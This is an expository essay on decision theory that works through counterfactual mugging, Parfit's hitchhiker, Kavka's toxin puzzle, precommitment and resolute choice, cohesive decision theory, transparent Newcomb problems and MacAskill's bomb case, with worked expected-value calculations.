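A reader's comment under Nesov's post makes that difficulty concrete. It introduces a second predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first predictor and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose that Clara will meet No-mega with probability p and Nesov's predictor otherwise. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should pay only if p is below about 0.33. (A reader who worked this out got 9/29, or 0.31, by entering the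 $100 as $1,000.)

Nesov's defenders replied that in the problem as stated, the first predictor is standing in front of Clara, and No-mega is only a possibility. But Clara knows this because she has met the first predictor and not No-mega, and a strict policy chooser may not use that observation to choose her policy. If she had thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, her best policy would be to refuse, with an expected gain of $5,000 against $2,475 for paying. A better reply, from another reader, was that a world with one predictor is more probable than a world with that predictor and a second one secretly scoring Clara's answer. The reader added that for every secret scorer that rewards refusal, there might just as well be one that rewards payment. This reply defends paying with a claim about Clara's prior, so someone with a different prior could reject it.

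Other readers raised the stakes. One supposed that on heads the predictor would have explained how to build safe artificial general intelligence, and that on tails it asks Clara to murder fifteen people. A few were willing. One objected that anybody who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. Another commenter reported feeling much less uncomfortable after imagining a world full of people who face such predictors. Some people may be willing to pay partly because they picture a repeated game, in which paying is an ordinary investment.

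### A version in which payers always win

In 2019, two LessWrong contributors independently proposed a symmetric version of the game, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. The predictor tosses the coin, tells the chooser how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. It then pays her $10,000 if it forecasts that she would have paid had the coin landed on the other side.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
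|---|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the chooser sees heads and treats her answer to tails as given, she saves $100 by refusing, whatever that answer is. She would reason the same way after tails, so she ends up with nothing however the coin lands, while a payer ends up with $9,900. Because the payer does better in both branches, comparing the two doesn't require averaging over branches.

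Supporters of paying use this example against a principle that seems to underlie Clara's refusal: once you know a fact, you should consider only possibilities in which it is true. They argue that a chooser who follows this principle in the symmetric game is certain to lose out.

But she can follow the principle and still collect the money, if she expects her two answers to match. Let m be the probability that her answer to tails matches the answer she now gives to heads. Paying is worth $10,000 × m − $100, and refusing is worth $10,000 × (1 − m). An ordinary evidential theorist, who has updated on heads and cares only about the branch she is in, pays whenever m is above 50.5 per cent. She pays for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem, because paying is evidence that she will receive the money. Clara has no money to expect, so someone can consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse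 in Nesov's.

The answers would probably match. Carlsmith discusses a person and her copy who make the same choice in separate rooms, and thinks their choices would very plausibly stay correlated if one wore a blue hat and the other a red one. He is less sure they would if a light signaled to one of them that the other had already chosen, because people might reason differently on seeing it. In the symmetric game, heads and tails are more like the hats, since they give the chooser no reason to treat the two requests differently.

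One proposed repair makes the prices unequal, with $100 due on heads and $200 on tails. A consistent reasoner might now pay one price and refuse the other, so her consistency no longer guarantees a match. But the change makes little difference. After tails, the evidential theorist now needs m to be above 51 per cent to justify paying, and anyone who would pay $100 for a good chance of $10,000 would probably pay $200 as well.

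A stronger repair would stipulate that the chooser sees no connection between her two answers. If she updates first, she then refuses both times, even if she compares whole policies. After heads, the best policy by her updated credences is "pay on tails only", which she expects to yield $10,000 and which requires her to refuse now. After tails, the best is "pay on heads only", which also requires her to refuse. The predictor foresees both refusals, so she gets nothing. If she compares policies by the prior instead, she pays both times and gets $9,900.

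This is a good argument for using the prior in games where doing so leaves the chooser richer in every branch. It gives Clara much less reason to pay, because paying leaves her poorer on tails. She could also give the heads branch some weight, but less than the tails branch she is in. With a weight of 1 on tails and w on heads, she pays whenever w is above 0.01, but the symmetric game does not determine what w should be.

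### Who receives the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases by who benefits. In *all-upside* cases, choosing from an earlier standpoint helps the agent in the situation it is actually in. Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast before choosing. An agent that does so treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that settles on taking one box without first using its knowledge of the forecast gets the million dollars.

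Counterfactual mugging is a *mixed-upside* case. The gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes exist by the time it has to pay. Demski says that the claim of higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior. Suppose Clara and her sister both know that the coin landed tails, but beforehand Clara thought it was fair and her sister gave heads a 1 in 200 chance. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 under Clara's prior and $50 − $99.50 = −$49.50 under her sister's, so they disagree about whether to pay even though they agree about everything that has happened. In the symmetric game, they would agree that always paying beats always refusing, because it leaves a chooser $9,900 better off whether the coin lands heads or tails.

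Demski notes that a decision theory can handle the all-upside cases without paying in the mixed-upside ones, whereas choosing whole policies by the prior does both. He thinks it plausible that the two kinds of case need separate mechanisms, with firmer guarantees for the all-upside cases.

A commenter replied that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case. In counterfactual mugging, the self who has seen tails exists whatever she does. In Agent Simulates Predictor, if the agent chose differently, its present situation would never have arisen. Demski accepted this and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

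An agent that accepted only the all-upside kind of updatelessness would keep its $100 in Nesov's game, but it would still modify itself to pay if someone warned it the day before. Demski told the commenter who insisted on reflective consistency that full updatelessness may be impossible when the coin is replaced by a mathematical fact the agent could work out for itself, such as a digit of pi. He suggested that theorists might then have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

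## Parfit's hitchhiker and the toxin puzzle: binding one's later self

Clara gets nothing for her $100, but in a case that Derek Parfit published in 1984, the person who has to pay has already received something worth far more. Ruth's car has broken down in a desert, and she will die unless someone drives her to town. She has no cash. A driver stops and studies her face. He will take her only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 in town and give it to him. He can't make her pay, and they will never meet again. Ruth values her life at $1,000,000 and has no scruples about breaking a promise. Whether or not she would pay once in town, the driver predicts her choice correctly with probability p.

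If her policy is to pay, she survives whenever the driver is right, so the policy is worth

p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $999,000 × p

If her policy is to refuse, she survives only when the driver is wrong, and the policy is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Paying is better once p exceeds 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50025, so the driver only has to do slightly better than a coin toss. At p = 0.99, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. Even with a fare of $500,000, paying would be better if the driver were right more than two-thirds of the time.

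Then they reach town. The driver can't take back the ride, and paying would leave Ruth $1,000 poorer. Causal and evidential theorists in her place both refuse, for the same reasons as in Anna's case.

Ruth's policy, unlike the clinic doctor's, affects what she observes, because a payer reaches town with probability p and a refuser with probability 1 − p. If half of all stranded travellers are payers and the driver is right 99 times in 100, then 99 of every 100 people he brings to town are payers. Ruth is harder to excuse than Clara if she refuses, because the benefit of being a payer goes to the same woman who has to pay, in the world she is actually in.

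### A reward for intending

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a reward for forming an intention, whether or not it is carried out. An eccentric billionaire shows a man, here called Paul, a toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Paul will get $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will check his intention. The money will reach his account hours before he is due to drink, and he is free to change his mind and keep it. If he would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness, intending to drink and then drinking is worth $995,000 to him, while intending to drink and then not drinking is worth the full $1,000,000.

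Paul can't aim for the full million, however. If at midnight he plans to change his mind in the morning, he doesn't intend to drink. Kavka remarks that at most Paul intends to intend. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either. Kavka regards intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so people can't form them at will. The prize gives Paul a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. It therefore can't produce that intention, just as it couldn't make him believe that it is raining when he can see that it isn't.

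Ruth's driver tries to predict whether she will pay, while Paul's scanner detects whether he intends to drink. If Ruth sincerely intends to pay but will lose her resolve at the cash machine, a driver who predicts well will foresee this and leave her behind. If Paul sincerely intends to drink and then, to his own surprise, changes his mind at breakfast, he keeps the million. A policy of drinking helps him only by letting him form the intention. Let q be the chance that someone who won't drink still passes the scan, perhaps through self-deception. If drinkers always pass, drinking is the better policy when q is below 0.995. On Kavka's account, q is close to zero for a clear-headed person.

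### Ropes, contracts and honest forecasts

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz considered what people can do if they foresee that they will abandon their plans. They can *precommit*, by removing later options or attaching penalties to them, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out. The standard example of precommitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster made this the central example of a 1979 book. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where cocaine addicts could leave a signed confession, which the staff would mail if the patient failed a drug test.

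Ruth could use a penalty contract like the one Nesov described for Clara, under which she forfeits $2,000 if she doesn't pay the driver. If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time and knows of the contract, it is worth at least $979,000 to her, but she needs someone in the desert to draw it up. In Kavka's story, the hero's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests similar devices. Paul could promise someone who would never release him that he will drink the toxin. He could also arrange that, if he doesn't drink, his fortune goes to the political party he likes least or a hitman kills him. Any of these would give him a reason to drink, and so enable him to intend to. But the hero's daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

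Ulysses needed ropes because the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. Ruth and Paul want the same things throughout, so they need to bind themselves for a different reason.

Strotz's other option later became known as *sophisticated choice*. The agent predicts what she will do at each later point and chooses the best present act given those predictions. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. A sophisticated chooser in her position stays at home. This takes only self-knowledge, which isn't enough to save Ruth. She correctly predicts that she would refuse to pay and understands why the driver is leaving, but she has no better option than to wait for another car.

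### Resolve and disposition

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later acts on it because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if deciding afresh. Ruth resolves in the desert to pay, the driver sees that she means it, and in town she pays. McClennen argued that resolute agents do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones, and don't have to spend resources on ropes and contracts.

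Meacham shows that Ruth needs more than willpower to do this. Suppose an agent always carries out her plans and always maximises expected utility when she acts. If her plan agrees with that standard, she does what she would have done without willpower. If it doesn't, she can't carry it out without giving up the standard. A resolute Ruth therefore has to judge her act in town by a different standard, and her defenders have to explain why that standard is rational.

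Some of the philosophers surveyed in Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and hold that it is rational to act as a beneficial way of deliberating prescribes. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, observes that an agent is still in rational control when she carries out a decision, so the decision can bind her only by having authority over her, not by taking over her body like a mechanism. The argument about not reconsidering helps someone who pays without thinking about it, but it does less for Ruth if she is already at the cash machine, wondering why she should pay.

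In 1986 David Gauthier compared *straightforward maximisers*, who take every advantage they can, with *constrained maximisers*, who keep mutually beneficial agreements with people they expect to do the same. If people can partly see one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers receive offers that others don't. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to have the constrained disposition, and therefore rational to act on it. Kavka's puzzle casts doubt on the last step, because Paul has excellent reasons to be disposed to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

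By 1994 Gauthier had replaced this test with another. An agent should carry out a plan if, when the time comes, she expects doing so to leave her better off than if she had never adopted it. Ruth passes this test and pays, since without the plan the driver would almost certainly have left her to die. Paul should drink, because $995,000 is better than nothing. Now suppose Clara had promised, before the predictor tossed its coin, to pay on tails. If it lands tails, paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never promised, so by the revised test she should refuse. A predictor that knew she reasons like this would have given her nothing on heads. The revised test therefore supports carrying out plans that turn out well for the agent who has to act on them, but not paying for gambles she has lost.

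Parfit agreed that Ruth should make herself someone who will pay, but denied that this makes paying rational. If a pill would give her an irresistible urge to keep promises, she would be rational to take it. Paying in town would still be irrational, though she would be glad of her irrationality. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*. His position is consistent, but Ruth can benefit from it only if she has the pill or some other way of changing herself. If the driver makes a mistake and she reaches town with her judgement intact, Parfit's view implies that she should keep the money.

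### Satan's apple

With infinitely many decisions, an agent may need to bind herself even if nobody predicts her behaviour. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. In Meacham's numerical version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

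Suppose Eve's choice about one piece doesn't affect her other choices. If she takes finitely many of the others, she can have this piece as well without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she will have to leave anyway, so she might as well take this piece too. Either way she should take it, and the same holds for every other piece. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none.

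If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can take the first million pieces and stop, which is worth almost 1. A plan she can revise won't help, because when Satan offers her piece 1,000,001, she has the same reason to take it as she had to take the first, and the same is true of every later piece. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and wanting only what is best for her. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he rightly recommends taking piece 37. If he were an evidential theorist and thought the other advisers were like him, he could treat his own refusal as evidence that they refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject this reasoning.

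The binding also has to be perfect. If Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she would be certain to take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she may be perfectly rational throughout, and that she suffers because she cannot bind herself.

Meacham rejects the principle behind this defence, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Saying that Eve would be all right if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would be all right in a different situation. The defence would be fair if every theory led such agents to disaster, but Meacham constructs one that doesn't.

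### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham calls it *cohesive decision theory*. It requires the agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a function that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her utilities and her available acts at the time. It is a policy whose inputs are states of mind instead of bare observations. The *cohesive expected utility* of a strategy CS is

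CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) × iu(w_i)

Here the w_i are possible worlds, ic gives the agent's initial credences, and iu gives her initial utilities. The colon can be read differently depending on one's theory of how choices bear on outcomes. In the evidential version, ic(w_i : CS) is her initial credence in w_i conditional on her following CS. In the causal version, it is roughly her initial credence that w_i would come about if she followed CS. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it prescribes for her present problem.

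The evidential version repeats Ruth's calculation in the desert, so she pays if the driver forecasts well. The causal version may not have her pay, because it has the same weakness as updateless CDT. She follows her strategy only in town, after the driver has made his forecast.

Meacham also discusses a bet, devised by Arntzenius, that ordinary evidential theorists lose. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win. She backs the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. Over ten games she can expect to lose $7. Before hearing any announcements, she would have bound herself to back the Yankees every time, for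 an expected gain of $7. Under cohesive decision theory, she backs the Yankees even though she never bound herself.

The theory has odd results too. It sends Meacham's alcoholic to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the formula scores each strategy as if she will follow it. She goes, and probably drinks. If an agent's values have changed, the formula also has her serve the old ones. Someone who once cared only about the happiness of others and now cares only about money would have to go on promoting happiness. Meacham's second version avoids this:

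CoEU₂(CS) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_j ic_i(w_j : CS) × u(w_j)

The agent now uses her present utilities u, and she no longer has to know her initial credences. She weights each set of credences ic_i that she might have started with by her present credence, cr(ic_i), that she started with it.

Meacham doubts that "initial" should mean the credences a person happened to have first, since those have no obvious authority. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Others had objected to him that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory prescribes. That is a fair reply to someone who assumes the standard theory, but it doesn't give Ruth a reason to care what her initial credences would have favoured. Meacham's reason for accepting a cohesive theory is the extent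 to which its verdicts are intuitively right.

Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory requires no willpower, foresight, plans or earlier commitments. Precommitment requires a person to foresee the situation and have some means of binding herself beforehand. Suppose Ruth faints before the driver arrives. He judges from her diary that she would pay, drives her to town and wakes her there. She has no chance to promise, resolve or sign anything. An updateless Ruth still pays, because she can work out in town which policy would have been best. But this reasoning could have helped her get the ride only if she already reasoned this way when she wrote the diary.

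### A causal theorist that rewrites itself

A computer program might precommit by rewriting its own decision procedure. If it follows causal decision theory when it does so, the rewritten program will treat forecasts differently depending on whether the forecaster gathered information before or after the rewrite.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett uses a version of Newcomb's problem that makes the timing clear. On Friday a psychologist predicts whether an agent will accept $1,000 that he will offer it on Monday. He puts $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account that Friday if he predicts that it will decline, and nothing if he predicts that it will accept. He relies only on facts about the world up to Friday. Declining corresponds to taking one box.

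Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on Saturday. It knows that on Monday it will meet this psychologist and a colleague of his, who makes the same offer but won't examine the agent until Sunday. As with Clara's promise before and after the scan, the timing matters, and the change can influence only the colleague's forecast. So the agent writes a successor that declines the colleague's offer and accepts the first psychologist's. If both psychologists forecast perfectly, agents collect the following amounts.

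| | Examined on Friday | Examined on Sunday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| CDT, rewritten on Saturday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Policy chosen by the prior throughout | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

A forecaster who works on Sunday from records made on Friday counts as a Friday forecaster, because Saturday's rewriting can't have affected those records. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her forecast before the agent is born, so a causal theorist can't influence it by binding herself in any way. An evidential theorist will rewrite herself on Saturday whichever of the two psychologists she faces, as long as she hasn't checked her bank balance.

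### One commitment to cover everything

A person who commits to one act at a time has no commitment for situations she didn't foresee. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by July 2026, proposes that she commit now to doing, in every future situation, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and says that for all practical purposes it makes her a follower of functional decision theory (FDT). If Ruth made this commitment last year, she pays the driver, even though she had never thought about deserts.

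Like Parfit, Schmied allows that paying may be irrational. He suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and that "commitment theory" is about how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He hopes this will appeal to philosophers who find FDT absurd, since they could act as FDT requires without believing that anyone can control the past or that unreal worlds matter. However, he thinks the view ultimately fails because nobody can avoid those metaphysical questions.

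People sometimes bind themselves just by deciding. Schmied's example is that telling oneself in the evening to get up early can be enough to get one out of bed. He describes the great commitment as a deeper change of the same sort, a loyalty to one's past self, and says it is an empirical question how much strain it can bear. One reader who replied to Schmied would pay a few hundred dollars to keep such a commitment, or give up a larger sum, but would not burn to death for it. A commitment of that strength is enough for Ruth to pay her fare. It doesn't help her in cases that demand more than she will bear, because a good predictor will see that she won't follow through.

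Another reader feared locking in a mistake. Schmied answered that the commitment is deliberately vague, and that people can decide they never meant anything like that if it seems to require something crazy. This makes the commitment safer to adopt but also weaker. In town, Ruth might decide that paying for a finished journey is crazy and that she never meant to do it. If the driver could foresee this, he would have left her in the desert, and her commitment would be no more useful than Eve's revisable plan to stop after a million pieces.

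Schmied also calls the great commitment tautologically good, since it can't be bad to commit oneself to what it would have been good to commit oneself to. But whether it is good depends on when one judges it and by which theory. A causal theorist who judges it on Saturday would leave out the psychologist who examined her on Friday. Someone who is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in a reply to Schmied, saying that a causal theorist who makes the great commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT", the successor in the second row of the table, not a follower of FDT. Schmied answers that almost nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the difference to matter. If he is right, a person loses little by making the full commitment today, but that doesn't make it good by definition.

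Suppose that Ruth sincerely promised to pay and is now at the cash machine. Kenny Easwaran, another of Schmied's readers, is among those who think that which act is best and which way of deciding is best are separate questions. He compares this to the conflict between judging single acts by their consequences and judging moral rules by theirs. On his view, Ruth can be right to have become someone who pays and still be wrong to pay. The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, rejects this as an account of FDT. An FDT agent takes its algorithm as given rather than comparing algorithms it might have had. It asks what the algorithm should output and regards that output as the rational act.

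Philosophers who defend *time-slice rationality* would say that Ruth's commitment has no authority over her now. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, sets out their view that every basic requirement of rationality concerns a single time. On this view, behaving rationally means doing what makes sense from one's present perspective, which doesn't include what one decided last year. Doody doesn't decide whether they are right, but he explains why breaking with one's past can seem irrational even if they are. People want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. Someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, and another nickel to swap back, spoils her story, which she could have protected by eating the apple and saying nothing.

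If making the great commitment left Ruth wanting to keep faith with her past self, a time-slice theorist can count that desire because it belongs to the present. If she would give more than $1,000 to satisfy it, paying the driver is the act she now likes best. Kavka ruled out this solution for Paul by stipulating that he is not one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. If Ruth isn't one either, a time-slice theorist will tell her to keep the money.

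## Transparent boxes and the bomb: when a policy decides what one will see

Ruth was far more likely to reach town if she was someone who would pay once she got there. Newcomb's problem has the same feature when both boxes are transparent, a version that Barnett credits to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Nora can see $1,000 in a small box, and she can see whether a large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the large one. Versions of the problem differ in what the predictor forecasts, and in this one it forecast what Nora would do if she saw the large box full. It filled the large box if it expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left the large box empty.

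Suppose Nora sees that the large box is full. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000, and leaving the small one gets her $1,000,000. A causal theorist takes both, as in Newcomb's original problem. This time an evidential theorist does too, because her act gives her no new evidence about money she can already see. But if the predictor never makes mistakes, neither theorist will ever see a full box. Each finds the large box empty and gets $1,000, while someone who would leave the small box gets $1,000,000.

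Now let the predictor be right 99 times in 100, and let Nora take the small box whenever the large one is empty. A policy of leaving the small box beside a full one is worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and a policy of taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Both figures are $1,000 more than Ruth's at the same accuracy, and the better policy changes at the same point, just above 50 per cent. Someone who thinks Ruth should pay and Nora should take both boxes therefore needs a reason that isn't about money. An evidential theorist also has a reason not to look inside the boxes. With the lid closed she would take one box and expect $990,000, so before seeing the boxes she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold.

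A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) who sees the full box asks what would follow if her procedure returned "take both" for the input "full". The forecast depends on that same output, so she imagines an empty box, even though she is looking at a million dollars. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this doesn't answer what would happen if she took both, since in the ordinary sense of the question she would have $1,001,000. She is instead supposing that FDT itself gives a different answer, and she may then judge an act entirely by situations in which nobody performs it.

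Leaving the small box still appeals to people who have never heard of FDT. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes undergraduates who favoured taking one box, few of them for evidential reasons. Many agreed that their argument carried over to transparent boxes, since committing oneself makes it likely that the predictor puts in the million. Schwarz replies that someone who has bound herself before the prediction carries out her plan like an automaton, rather than *deciding* to leave the small box.

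### A forecast about the empty box

Suppose the predictor instead forecasts what Nora would do if she saw the large box empty, and fills the large box if it predicts she would still leave the small one. Nora has four policies, and the table gives the value of each under both rules when the predictor is right 99 times in 100.

| Policy | Forecast about a full box | Forecast about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
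| Leave the small box either way | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both either way | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Leave it if the large box is full, take it if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take it if the large box is full, leave it if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |

Under the second rule, the best policy has Nora take both boxes when the large one is full, which nobody finds strange. It also has her leave the $1,000 behind when the large box is empty, so she goes home with nothing. If the predictor were perfect, she would never have to do this, because her willingness to do it would guarantee her a full box. With this predictor, one in 100 people who adopt the policy have to do it.

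Under the first rule, a person who gives up $1,000 has a million dollars in front of her, like Ruth, who is alive when she pays. Under the second, her position is more like Clara's, because the policy has benefited only people who saw something else. Readers who don't notice which rule applies can misunderstand each other. In Demski's *Coherent Care*, an updateless agent leaves the small box when the other box is empty, and a reader who assumed the first rule called the example wrong.

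### The bomb

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case that resembles the second rule but is much harsher. Leo, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she expected him to take Right, and put nothing there if she expected him to take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts.

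MacAskill's predictor made her forecast by simulating the chooser, but MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated chooser saw. A reader pointed out that this matters. If the simulated Leo saw no bomb, he took Left because it was free, so the real Leo sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a rare mistake. His best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, and nobody has to burn. Schmied restores the conflict by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the chooser would do on seeing a bomb.

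Let D be the number of dollars Leo would pay to avoid this death. If his policy is to take Left even when he sees a bomb, Left will almost certainly be empty, and his expected loss is D/10²⁴ dollars. If his policy is to take Right, he will almost certainly see a bomb and pay the $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than about 10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output in dollars.

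Taking Left is the better policy even at much higher failure rates. If D is $10 million, the predictor only has to fail less than about once in 100,000 times. Leo might refuse to put any price on his life, but then he should also refuse to cross a road to collect $100, because crossing carries a small risk of death.

### The objection

Leo can see the bomb, and he knows what is in each box and what each act will bring. If he takes Right, he loses $100 and goes on with a happy life. If he takes Left, he burns to death and gains nothing, because the $100 that his policy would usually have saved is of no use to him dead. He will never meet another agent or face another forecast, so he has no reputation to protect. MacAskill holds that nobody needs a theory of expected utility in such a case. Under his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain of its circumstances and of what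 each act will yield must choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle, and MacAskill thinks the result is much less plausible than even the worst verdicts of CDT or EDT. One objection is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything. MacAskill answers that a similar principle for near certainty would serve as well.

Schwarz makes the same complaint with lower stakes. In his example, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", Schwarz writes. A reader replied that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer were unreliable enough. With exposure costing $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if someone who would refuse gets blackmailed less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz answered that he needs only one possible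 case in which the blackmailer is that reliable. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Is Leo just unlucky?

Demski's comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique appear beneath the published version. He compares Leo to a gambler who bets at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The bet was a good one, and someone had to end up in the rare case where it loses.

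But the gambler has already lost and has nothing left to decide, whereas Leo can still avoid his loss. The comparison shows that taking Left was a good policy, which MacAskill can accept, but it doesn't show that Leo should now carry it out.

MacAskill also doubts that performance by the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the best choice by his prior. Demski's reply is decisive. The best policy by that prior is to eat whichever kind one turns out to like, which in this case is hummus.

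Seeing the bomb is also evidence about which box a person will take. Suppose she was 99 per cent sure beforehand that she would take Left. People who take Left see a bomb once in 10²⁴ times, and people who take Right nearly always see one, so if she sees a bomb she should be all but certain that she is about to take Right. Anyone who would lose their nerve at the last moment will take Right, whatever theory they hold, and should expect to see a bomb and pay $100.

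### Which agents do better?

Supporters of FDT often argue that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people one compares. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more, and among people who see a bomb, those who take Right survive. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the situations that their dispositions bring about or prevent. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count these, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory.

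Schwarz adds that an engineer might not choose FDT anyway. In a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if it finds that a person would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's problem. People who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a later attack on FDT, calls such comparisons unfair because, for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers. Schwarz thinks the demon is as fair as the original predictor, since each rewards a disposition.

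The Revenge case refutes the claim that one-boxers do better everywhere. It is less of a problem for choosing policies by a prior, because the prior can include both games. If Nora expects to face one of them, and both predictors are perfect, being a one-boxer in the original problem is the better policy only if she thinks that problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. One of Schwarz's readers argues that it is far more likely, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character, and seldom punish trustworthiness. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity and about one another, so a causal theorist with ordinary human values would often cooperate anyway.

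### Could the chooser be the simulation?

A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ times is nearly perfect, and Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the chooser's thoughts. If minds depend only on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious and can't tell that it isn't the real person. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist should then take one box, because she may be the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the predictor to put in the million. Neal would take both boxes against less accurate predictors, which could work today using statistical patterns.

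The same reasoning leads Nora to leave the small box. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation in which she sees a full box, and she cares what the real Nora gets. If she expects to leave the small box, she has about an even chance of being the simulation, so she risks $1,000 for a good chance of causing the real Nora to gain nearly $1 million. If she expects to take both boxes, the real Nora will rarely see a full box, so she is probably the simulation and has even more reason to leave the small box.

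Leo's reasoning supports whichever choice he expects to make. If he expects to take Left, the real Leo almost never sees a bomb, so Leo, who sees one, is almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left saves the real Leo $100 at almost no risk. If he expects to take Right, the real and the simulated Leo both see a bomb. He then has an even chance of being real, so he takes Right, because taking Left would mean an even chance of burning to death to save $100.

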